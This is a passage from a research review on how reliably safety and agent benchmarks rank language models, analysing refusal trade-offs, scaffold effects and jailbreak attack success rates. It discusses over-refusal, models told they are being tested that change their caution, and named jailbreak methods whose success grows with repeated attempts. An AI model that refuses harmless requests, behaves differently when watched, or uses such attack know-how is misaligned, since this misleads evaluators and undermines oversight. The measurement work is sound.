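| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained similarity score and a classifier |
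| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for particular phrases |

The first factor, refusal strictness, involves a trade-off because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering such harmless requests. The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

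This explains part of what Gringras found, because TruthfulQA and OR-Bench appear in both studies. A strict model should do well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones, whatever its truthfulness score. But the eight benchmarks did not include BBQ or the sycophancy items, so the factors can't explain why models changed rank on those.

Some criteria favour two factors, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. The factors also line up exactly with how the benchmarks score responses, as the third column of the table shows. For example, AdvBench consists largely of blunt harmful requests and seems to have little in common with a benchmark of health questions, yet the two share a factor and both are scored by searching for phrases. Part of the pattern might therefore come from the judges instead of the models. Scoring all eight benchmarks with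 the same judge would help to settle this.

The correlations also give a second estimate of how many benchmarks a dependable average needs. If the abilities are put on a common scale, the average correlation between benchmarks equals the generalizability coefficient of a single benchmark. Across all eight benchmarks, this average is only 0.10, so reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take 4 × 0.90/0.10 = 36 benchmarks. That is surprisingly close to the 48 from Gringras's data, given that the two studies share few benchmarks and use different scales. If the score only has to cover harmful requests, about three benchmarks would be enough, because the average correlation among five such benchmarks is 0.57.

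An evaluator can measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests with fairly little effort, but "safety", defined as the average of every benchmark with that label, is much harder to measure. Reversing the score on OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation among the three refusal benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. But the reversed score rewards needless refusals, so the resulting average would measure strictness, and a model that refused every request would rank first.

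### Disagreement within a benchmark

Even refusal may not be a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard with four datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Almost every model passes almost every item on three of them, so scores on those three no longer differ enough to compare models. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, is 67%.

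Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models with one or more dimensions to 81 AI models' results on 398 HarmBench items, then used them to predict held-out results. Using separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text gave clearly better predictions than the best one-dimensional model. The copyright dimension was the most distinct, correlating at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, which makes sense because a model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it has memorised them. The direct and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.79, but separating them still improved predictions slightly once the copyright items were removed.

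The choice of dimension also affects comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, 13 items were unexpectedly easy for one company's models. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models within each of the three types of request instead, only one such item remained. The overall score may have mixed different behaviours together, or matching by request type may have hidden a real difference between the companies. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

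Other studies mostly found similar results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings on 56 benchmarks. Rankings agreed consistently across benchmarks that claim to measure the same capability, but not across those that claim to measure the same safety concept. The paper does not attribute this to poor construction, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions. For agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined the scores of 18 models and did not infer a general safety factor. By one standard test, the main dimension in the scores was no stronger than random data could produce. An apparent trade-off between two of its benchmarks also disappeared when more models were included, so patterns found in small sets of models may be unreliable.

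*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that 37 behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, cohere into a general factor. The results don't necessarily conflict. All 37 behaviours were tested in one framework, and a shared scenario style or judge can make scores rise and fall together. A general factor also needn't explain all the variance. The one in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explained almost half, so models' rankings can still differ between benchmarks. A good test would be to score the same models on the 37 behaviours and the refusal benchmarks, using the same judge.

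### What a shortened benchmark can show

Item response theory can also make benchmarks much shorter. The information that a task provides about a model's ability is λ_t² p_mt(1 − p_mt), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. A task that the model passes 99% of the time provides only a twenty-fifth as much. A short test therefore uses tasks with high discrimination and suitable difficulty. The test can be the same for every model, or it can be adaptive, with each new task selected based on the model's earlier responses.

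Short fixed and adaptive tests both reproduce full rankings well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each of their three factors. On models not used to select the items, the refusal test reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for 25 random items. For truthfulness, the figures were 0.83 and 0.67. Adaptive tests of about ten items reproduced the rankings on three individual benchmarks with correlations of 0.92 or higher. The advantage over random selection shrinks as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

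Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, obtained similar savings on six benchmarks. They also argue that ability estimates can separate models with scores close to 100%. On 1,000 red-team prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this separation is real, since a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and 99.9% means one. But the difference between one failure and three could easily be luck, and the log-odds scale makes it look large.

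Both studies held back some models and checked the short test against the full benchmark, which includes the short test's items, so neither shows that a short test supports claims about other harmful requests. In generalizability theory's terms, the results generalize over models but treat the tasks as fixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that shortening the test doesn't extend the benchmark's scope, and that the selected items may not remain informative for future models.

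Selecting tasks for high discrimination may even make matters worse. A decision study assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but this selection favors tasks whose results correlate strongly with the benchmark's main dimension. Tasks on which particular models do unexpectedly well or badly often have low discrimination, so the selection tends to drop them. An evaluator who then estimated σ²_mt from the short test would underestimate it and overestimate the coefficient. The selection also leaves out a request that every model but one refuses, because it adds little information about the ranking, although that one failure might be the most important result in the benchmark.

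Short tests are better suited to checking whether a model has changed, because that claim concerns only the items tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model, reached through its usual online service, scored differently on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items than it had two months earlier. Repeating the test would by itself have changed about 2%, so the model had apparently changed while keeping the same name. They also told models that they were being tested and should be extremely cautious. When the models applied this caution to only some items, a check for improbable patterns of passes and failures caught at least 90% of cases. When they applied it to every item, the check caught 35%, though comparing the models' abilities with earlier estimates caught most of the rest. A model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

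Running fewer items per benchmark would also let evaluators cover more benchmarks. Ten items from each of 48 benchmarks would come to 480, fewer than the 520 in AdvBench alone. To pick informative items, someone would first have to run all 48 benchmarks in full on a large group of models, and repeat this as models improve. Ten random items per benchmark would not require those runs and would still be a fair sample of each benchmark's tasks.

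## Do rankings of AI agents survive a change of scaffold?

The scaffolds in Gringras's study mostly wrapped a few extra model calls around a multiple-choice question, whereas an agent can't open a file or click a link without its scaffold. The best data on whether agent rankings survive a change of scaffold come from capability tests, which measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether it resists misuse. All but one of the studies in this section use capability tests.

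### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 agent runs. Of these, 29,923 come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University. The rest come from the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks. On most HAL benchmarks, one scaffold is general-purpose and the others were built for that benchmark. Each reasoning setting counts as a separate model here, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two models.

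These data rank complete systems (a model with its scaffold) very dependably, but they rank the underlying models much less dependably.

| Benchmark | Scaffolds in the data | Eρ² for systems | Eρ² for models | Eρ² for models, unlimited tasks | Scaffolds needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 16 |
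| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 9 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 4 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 2 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 2 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 1 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 1 |

The figures for models evidently apply to a test in a single scaffold, since they match the published variance components only if n_s is 1. The last column extrapolates from them with the ceiling formula for decision studies and assumes unlimited tasks.

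The two sets of coefficients differ because how well a model works with a particular scaffold counts as signal when buying a finished agent but as error when comparing models. In these data, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites and already has 300 tasks, the gain would be only 0.005.

A coefficient can be low because the models perform similarly, even if scaffolds don't have unusually large effects. On Online-Mind2Web, general differences between models account for only 0.9% of the variation, and the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 2.9%. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software-engineering tasks, the figures are 14.2% and 13.0%. Rankings on Online-Mind2Web are unreliable because the tested models are so similar on it that even a small interaction can reorder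 them.

### Inter-scaffold reliability

Hardy and colleagues also introduce a coefficient for the question in this section's title. Suppose an evaluator picks two scaffolds at random and runs the same models on the same n_t tasks in both. Inter-scaffold reliability is the correlation she should expect between the two sets of model scores:

ρ_ss′ = (σ²_m + σ²_mt/n_t) / (σ²_m + σ²_mt/n_t + σ²_ms + σ²_mts,e/n_t)

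The numerator contains the variance that the two sets of scores share. This includes general differences between models (σ²_m) and luck with the tasks (σ²_mt/n_t), because a model that happens to suit the sampled tasks benefits in both scaffolds. The coefficient can therefore be high even if other tasks would produce a different ranking. The denominator adds the two sources of variance that differ between scaffolds. The idea comes from inter-rater reliability, with scaffolds in place of raters.

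The estimated correlations range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947), where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.852 means that two randomly chosen models keep their order in about 82% of scaffold changes. At 0.151, they keep it in about 55%, compared with 50% by chance.

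The interval for Online-Mind2Web is wide, from 50% (chance) to about 70%, because the benchmark has only two scaffolds. The data for SWE-bench Verified Mini are in some ways weaker, because its 24 models appear in only 26 combinations with scaffolds, so very few models ran in both. Its one-scaffold ceiling is 0.55 in the Bayesian analysis, but 0.87 when the published maximum-likelihood estimates are put into the same formula. For AssistantBench and USACO, the maximum-likelihood estimates show no general differences between models, which makes the ceiling zero. The coefficients for complete systems are much less sensitive to the method, falling to 0.82 on AssistantBench and staying between 0.89 and 0.99 elsewhere. The results therefore support the contrast between systems and models well, but don't establish the coefficient for models on any one benchmark.

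### Pooling nine benchmarks

Combining benchmarks gives steadier estimates because some models and scaffolds appear on several of them. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The published standard deviations on the log-odds scale are 0.78 for models, 0.52 for model by benchmark, 0.36 for model by scaffold and 0.55 for the three-way interaction. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the error variance is 0.52² + 0.36² + 0.55², or about 0.70. The model variance is 0.78², or 0.61, so the coefficient is 0.46. With nine benchmarks, the two terms that involve benchmarks are divided by nine, so the error variance falls to 0.19 and the coefficient rises to 0.76.

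Two thirds of the remaining error comes from the interaction between model and scaffold, which adding benchmarks can't reduce. Running every model in a second scaffold would raise the ceiling to about 0.84. But the standard deviation of this interaction could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.61, which would put the ceiling for nine benchmarks and one scaffold anywhere from 0.90 down to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues found the same qualitative benefit from pooling in the Harbor Index, though they could use only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks each. In the HAL set, removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than removing any other benchmark did. They traced most of the loss to one of that benchmark's scaffolds, CORE-Agent, which separates the models unusually well.

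To check their model estimates, they compared them with rankings on four agent benchmarks outside HAL. They did the same for the plain average of each model's HAL scores. Two of the outside benchmarks share tasks with HAL, so they first removed the overlapping HAL benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Outside benchmark | Models in common | τ, plain HAL average | τ, estimated model effect |
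|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Average | – | 0.46 | 0.79 |

On average, the estimated effects put about 89% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 73% for the plain average. The ordering improves on all four benchmarks, but none of the individual improvements is statistically clear, and three of the benchmarks have only six or seven models in common with HAL. Many models were not tested on every benchmark or were run in only one scaffold, which distorts the plain average. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting for test difficulty rather than from separating the effects of models and scaffolds.

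### A 0.3% effect and a 28-point effect

Other studies seem to disagree about whether scaffolds matter. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) attribute 32% of the variation in coding results to tasks, 2.7% to models and 0.3% to scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points.

Part of the conflict comes from confusing main effects with interactions. A scaffold can have a large main effect, lowering every model's score by the same amount, without changing their ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) cites HAL results for SWE-bench Verified Mini in a specialist coding scaffold and in HAL's general-purpose one. Switching to the general-purpose scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 at medium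 effort from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet stayed 22 points ahead. o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than the other two, and only that extra loss is an interaction.

The two controlled studies published the score of every combination, so their components can be calculated and compared. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three coding scaffolds on 642 repaired software tasks. The mini-swe-agent scaffold offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

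| Tasks solved | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Starace registered hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct, with a fuller set of tools than in Gringras's study. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who could send the answer back. The third wrote a complete plan before doing anything. These are the results for the 86 Level 2 questions, the harder of the two sets in the study:

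| Correct answers | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

Each scaffold has a different winner. The same analysis of variance as in the earlier example with three models and four attacks gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

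| | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GAIA, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Scaffolds | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Model by scaffold, with noise | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Eρ² for models with one scaffold | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| The same without the weakest model | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The main effect of scaffolds is about eight times as large on GAIA, which explains most of the apparent disagreement but does not affect how models rank. The interaction between models and scaffolds is four times as large on GAIA, but the differences between models are also larger. The study with the 0.3% effect and the study with the 28-point effect therefore give almost the same coefficient for ranking models.

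Both coefficients depend heavily on a single weak model, as the bottom row shows. Inkling and Haiku each finish last in every scaffold, so any test that includes them will look dependable. Without Inkling, only two models remain in the data from Dan and colleagues, and their order changes between scaffolds by margins small enough to be chance. A coefficient from two or four models is very rough, but the bottom row is still more useful than the one above it for choosing among the leading models. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in each of seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, found that individual interactions between model and scaffold were similarly sensitive. Removing one model cut another model's advantage in a particular scaffold from 4.6 points to 1.9.

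High scores also compress the differences between scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Inkling's score varies by 7.5 points between scaffolds over all the tasks, but by 22 points on the 51 hardest, of which it solves between 21 and 32 depending on the scaffold. When most systems solve almost every task, the scaffold can be expected to account for as little as a third of a per cent of the variation.

The GAIA results depend on how attempts cut short by a software defect are counted. The defect, in how Anthropic's software reported failed web requests, ended about a fifth of Opus's attempts in the plan-first scaffold and a sixth in the one with a rater. The table leaves those attempts out. Counting them as wrong answers halves the largest gap, from 28 points to 14, and puts GPT-5.5 and Gemini in the top two places in every scaffold. It also raises the coefficient without Haiku from 0.27 to 0.86.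 Leaving the attempts out seems fairer, since the models didn't cause the defect. But the defect occurred when agents fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may have been easier.

The other problem is that ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so its results don't separate the effect of the scaffold's structure from the effect of its tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their average scores differ by only three points, but Gemini scores 11 points higher with the scaffold that plans first, while Haiku scores 26 points lower. So the tools may explain much of the average difference between scaffolds, but they can't explain all of the interaction between scaffold and model.

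### Entries that teams choose themselves

Public leaderboards include far more scaffolds than any controlled study, but the teams that submit entries choose which models to pair them with. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model and scaffold behind 61 of the 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The other entries didn't identify exactly one model. For models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a gap of 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard are within 8.8 points of each other.

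Such ranges exaggerate the difference from the controlled studies, because a range grows with the number of scaffolds. If scaffold effects are normally distributed, the range averages about 3.0 standard deviations for nine scaffolds and 1.7 for three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29.8-point range therefore implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, less than the 16 or 17 implied by Opus's 28-point range on GAIA.

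Besides using different scaffolds, teams put different amounts of effort into their entries, tune scaffold and model together, and submit at different times. When a team entered the same scaffold with the same model more than once, the median gap between its scores was 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three entries using a scaffold listed as epam-ai-run, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The scaffold had presumably changed between submissions.

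Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions between model and scaffold, and six remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In one, the ranking of two scaffolds, epam-ai-run and Agentless, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. That interaction was 15.1 points, or about 75 tasks, which is less than the 116 tasks separating the three epam-ai-run entries. The tests account for chance variation across tasks but not for changes in the software, so the reversal may reflect which version each model was run with.

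They also fitted an equation with only main effects to 20 combinations of model and scaffold, and it explained 98.9% of the variation. This is little evidence that interactions are small, because with ten scaffolds and seven models the equation has 16 free parameters for 20 results and would fit closely almost whatever the data looked like. The leaderboard is good evidence that a published score depends on more than the model, which is all Liu and colleagues claim, but it can't provide a trustworthy estimate of σ²_ms.

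### Similar scaffolds, different scaffolds and reruns

How much the scaffold matters also depends on which scaffolds an evaluator compares. The three coding scaffolds in SWE-Bench Pro V2 do roughly the same job. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) likewise compared three established coding scaffolds, using seven models. Averaged over the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by less than two points on a set of 447 tasks. On 45 hard tasks, each scaffold was the best for at least one model, and swapping scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same agent in the same scaffold also changed 13%. An evaluator who runs each combination once could easily mistake this variation between runs for an interaction between model and scaffold.

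HAL's scaffolds differ more, because most of its comparisons are between a generalist scaffold and a specialist one. In their pooled analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same overall score but fail on different tasks. Unlike the changes between reruns, this pattern holds across several models that use the same scaffold, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

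*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold, and its results suggest why a scaffold can help one model more than another. The models themselves initiated almost all fixes to their mistakes, so success often depended on whether the scaffold reported a failure in a form the model could use. Models did not always perform best with their own developer's scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark.

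*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a small study of customer-service agents, adds little evidence on whether rankings survive a change of scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points, but that is a difference of four tasks out of 15. Scaffolds accounted for 2.9% of the variation and models for 0.8%. With only 180 attempts, one for each combination of model, scaffold and task, chance alone could give the four scaffolds a share of up to about 1.7% on average and the three models up to about 1.1%. The models' share is therefore below its chance level, and the scaffolds' share is not far above its own.

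### From capability to safety

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) comes closest to measuring safety. It tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. Average compliance across the models differed little between scaffolds, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model, at 93.6%, when a reviewer checked its work, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules. The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). The study also included no attackers, so it provides little evidence about robustness to attacks.

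The same reasoning about study design applies to safety evaluations, because the algebra is the same whether a pass means a solved task or a refused request. An evaluator who wants to rank models still needs to test each one in several scaffolds, and should check whether the coefficient depends on one model that is much weaker than the rest.

The variance components may differ in size between task completion and attack success rates. Developers build scaffolds to get tasks done, and a feature that helps with that could make attacks easier or harder. For example, a scaffold that passes the full output of every command back to the model helps it correct mistakes, but also delivers any malicious instructions hidden in that output. Another scaffold might shorten or label outside text and block some of those instructions by accident. If some models resist hidden instructions well and others don't,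 their attack success rates would differ more under the first scaffold than under the second. σ²_ms could then be much larger for attack success rates than for task completion. It could also be smaller if every model refuses nearly everything in every scaffold.

Safety decisions also rely more on absolute scores than leaderboards do. Hardy and colleagues found that the index of dependability (Φ) on the percentage scale stayed near zero for several HAL benchmarks even as they added tasks, and they advise against using these data for absolute claims about models. A 34-point drop shared by two models doesn't change their ranking, but a shift of that size in an attack success rate would determine whether either model met a fixed limit for release.

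## How much does the choice of attack change the score?

Red-team data add a facet that the agent benchmarks in the last section didn't have: the attack. It is harder to define than tasks or scaffolds because it covers several choices at once. An evaluator who reports an ASR has chosen a method, such as a published jailbreak, and its settings, such as the wording of a template. She has also chosen how many attempts to allow and who or what makes them, which could be a volunteer, a professional or another language model. Evaluators often name only the method when they publish a rate.

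### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that only a threat model can define. Their threat model consists of a criterion for success, which the judge may misapply; a distribution of goals (the harmful requests that attackers would want a model to answer); and conditions such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the target. In generalizability theory's terms, the threat model describes the universe of generalization, and the probability is the universe score.

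Despite its name, the "attack success rate" in most jailbreaking papers is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. It therefore depends on how many attempts each goal gets.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model chose one for the judge, while GCG produced a single response. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

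If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. A request that the model answers harmfully once in a hundred times would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation, but almost never under the rule applied to GCG, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 chances, using the intermediate attempts it already generates.

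### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

Extra attempts raise some models' attack success rates (ASR) more than others. With K independent attempts per task, a model's expected ASR is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_mt)^K, where p_mt is the probability that one attempt on task t succeeds against model m. Two models with similar average probabilities can therefore have very different rates when K is large. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding against model A on every task, and a 50% chance against model B on 12% of tasks but no chance on the rest. As K grows, A's expected ASR rises from 5% towards 100%, while B's rises from 6% to at most 12%.

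| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 12% |

Model A looks slightly safer with one attempt and far less safe with ten. A decision study can't resolve this by averaging over more runs, because the one-attempt and ten-attempt rates measure different quantities. The evaluator has to choose the number of attempts, K, to match the attacker she is worried about, and then treat it as fixed.

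Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mechanism in real responses. Using two Llama 2 models, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests in each of 49 sampling configurations. The single-response ASR stayed near 20% in most configurations, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses varied much more. In some configurations, many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed, so the average barely changed.

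They also tested simply repeating a request. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A large comparison by Chu and colleagues tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about as many attempts. The best reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% shows how repetition affects a score but doesn't measure danger. Still, a jailbreak's success rate after 50 attempts means little without the rate for 50 attempts with the unaltered request.

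*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 50 requests from AdvBench. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts per request, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%. The same success rate per attempt could explain both the zero and the 50%. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, about half would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and 50 single attempts would all fail about 70% of the time. Some of the increase may also come from judge errors, since each extra response is another chance for a mistake.

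Changing the number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, on Vicuna-7B, first with the limits from their main benchmark and then with at most five responses each.

| Response limits | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for DeepInception, 25 for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| 5 for each | 66% | 16% |

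Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The change in responses may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also used one search instead of five separate ones. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance.

The same attacks can produce very different scores depending on how successes are counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The organisers' attack success rate (ASR), which divides successes by user sessions, averaged 12.7%. Every model eventually violated its rules on every target behaviour, which gives a rate of 100% if one success per behaviour is enough.

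### The settings of one method

Most methods have settings, and authors usually publish the results for the best ones. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to accompany the best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and mean ASR, divided by the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

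This measure is zero if all configurations work equally well, and close to one if only a few work. Union Coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one tested configuration.

Maple and colleagues calculated both for two methods, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests from HarmBench and a few small open-weight models.

| Method and target | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
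|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The best success rate for bijection learning on Mistral-7B is five times the average, but the size of that gap depends on which configurations are averaged. The attack works well only when one of its two settings has a particular value. The six configurations tested at that value succeed between 49% and 81% of the time, and the VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.19 when it is calculated from those six alone. An evaluator can raise it again by adding configurations that no attacker would use. Maple and colleagues ask authors to state the distribution of configurations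 behind the mean, which amounts to defining the universe of configurations.

Union Coverage also has the problem of unequal attempts, because attacks get 36 chances to succeed on a request that faces 36 configurations. Maple and colleagues take the gap between the best configuration and the union as evidence that different configurations succeed on different requests. The PAIR results can be explained without such differences. At the greatest depth on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes had been independent, at least one template would have succeeded on 93% of requests, but the observed figure was 88%, so the templates tended to succeed on the same requests. To show that variety helps, an evaluator would have to compare the union with the best template given the same total number of fresh attempts.

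Both models faced the same nine PAIR configurations, so the variation in ASR can be roughly split into components. The standard deviation between configurations is about 17 percentage points, mostly because of the number of rounds. The interaction between model and configuration has a standard deviation of about 4 points, no more than chance could produce with 100 requests. Qwen3-0.6B had the higher ASR in all nine configurations. PAIR's settings therefore have a large effect on absolute ASR but, for these two models, almost no effect on which one ranks higher.

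Changing the method does reverse that order. Under bijection learning, Mistral-7B is the more vulnerable of the two models by best rate, mean rate and Union Coverage. An evaluator who varied only PAIR's settings would have found a consistent ranking and missed the reversal.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how models and attacks interact. It tested 30 published attacks on ten models, always using requests from AdvBench and judging the responses with GPT-4o. The average attack success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% (for six attacks) to 94%. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B and always succeeded against Qwen3-14B.

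GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.1%, and completely resisted half of the thirty attacks. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. An evaluator who picked four of the attacks at random would miss both of these about 75% of the time.

Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they search for a prompt that works. The averages for two of these groups show the same pattern as the invented example in the first section, where the choice of attack changed which model looked safer.

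| | Attacks that sample many candidates | Attacks that adapt to the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9% | 26.8% |

GPT-5.1 is much safer than GPT-4 against adaptive attacks but slightly less safe against sampling attacks. However, the sampling group has only five attacks, and two of them are variants of one method that succeed against GPT-5.1 94% and 90% of the time. The other three average about 24%, so GPT-5.1 seems to be weak against that one method more than against sampling in general. Because attacks in the same group can differ this much, evaluators should be wary of testing one and treating it as representative.

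Each attack in this grid has its own settings and number of attempts, so differences between columns may partly reflect unequal effort rather than the attack method. Unequal effort can't easily explain why the same attack does well against one model and fails against another, because both models faced it with the same settings.

Nguyen and colleagues published a smaller grid that is complete enough for an analysis of variance. It covers eight methods, three models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) and 50 requests. Using the rates from their language-model judge, the procedure from the earlier example with three models and four attacks gives these components:

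| Source | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models (σ²_m) | 0.032 | 41% |
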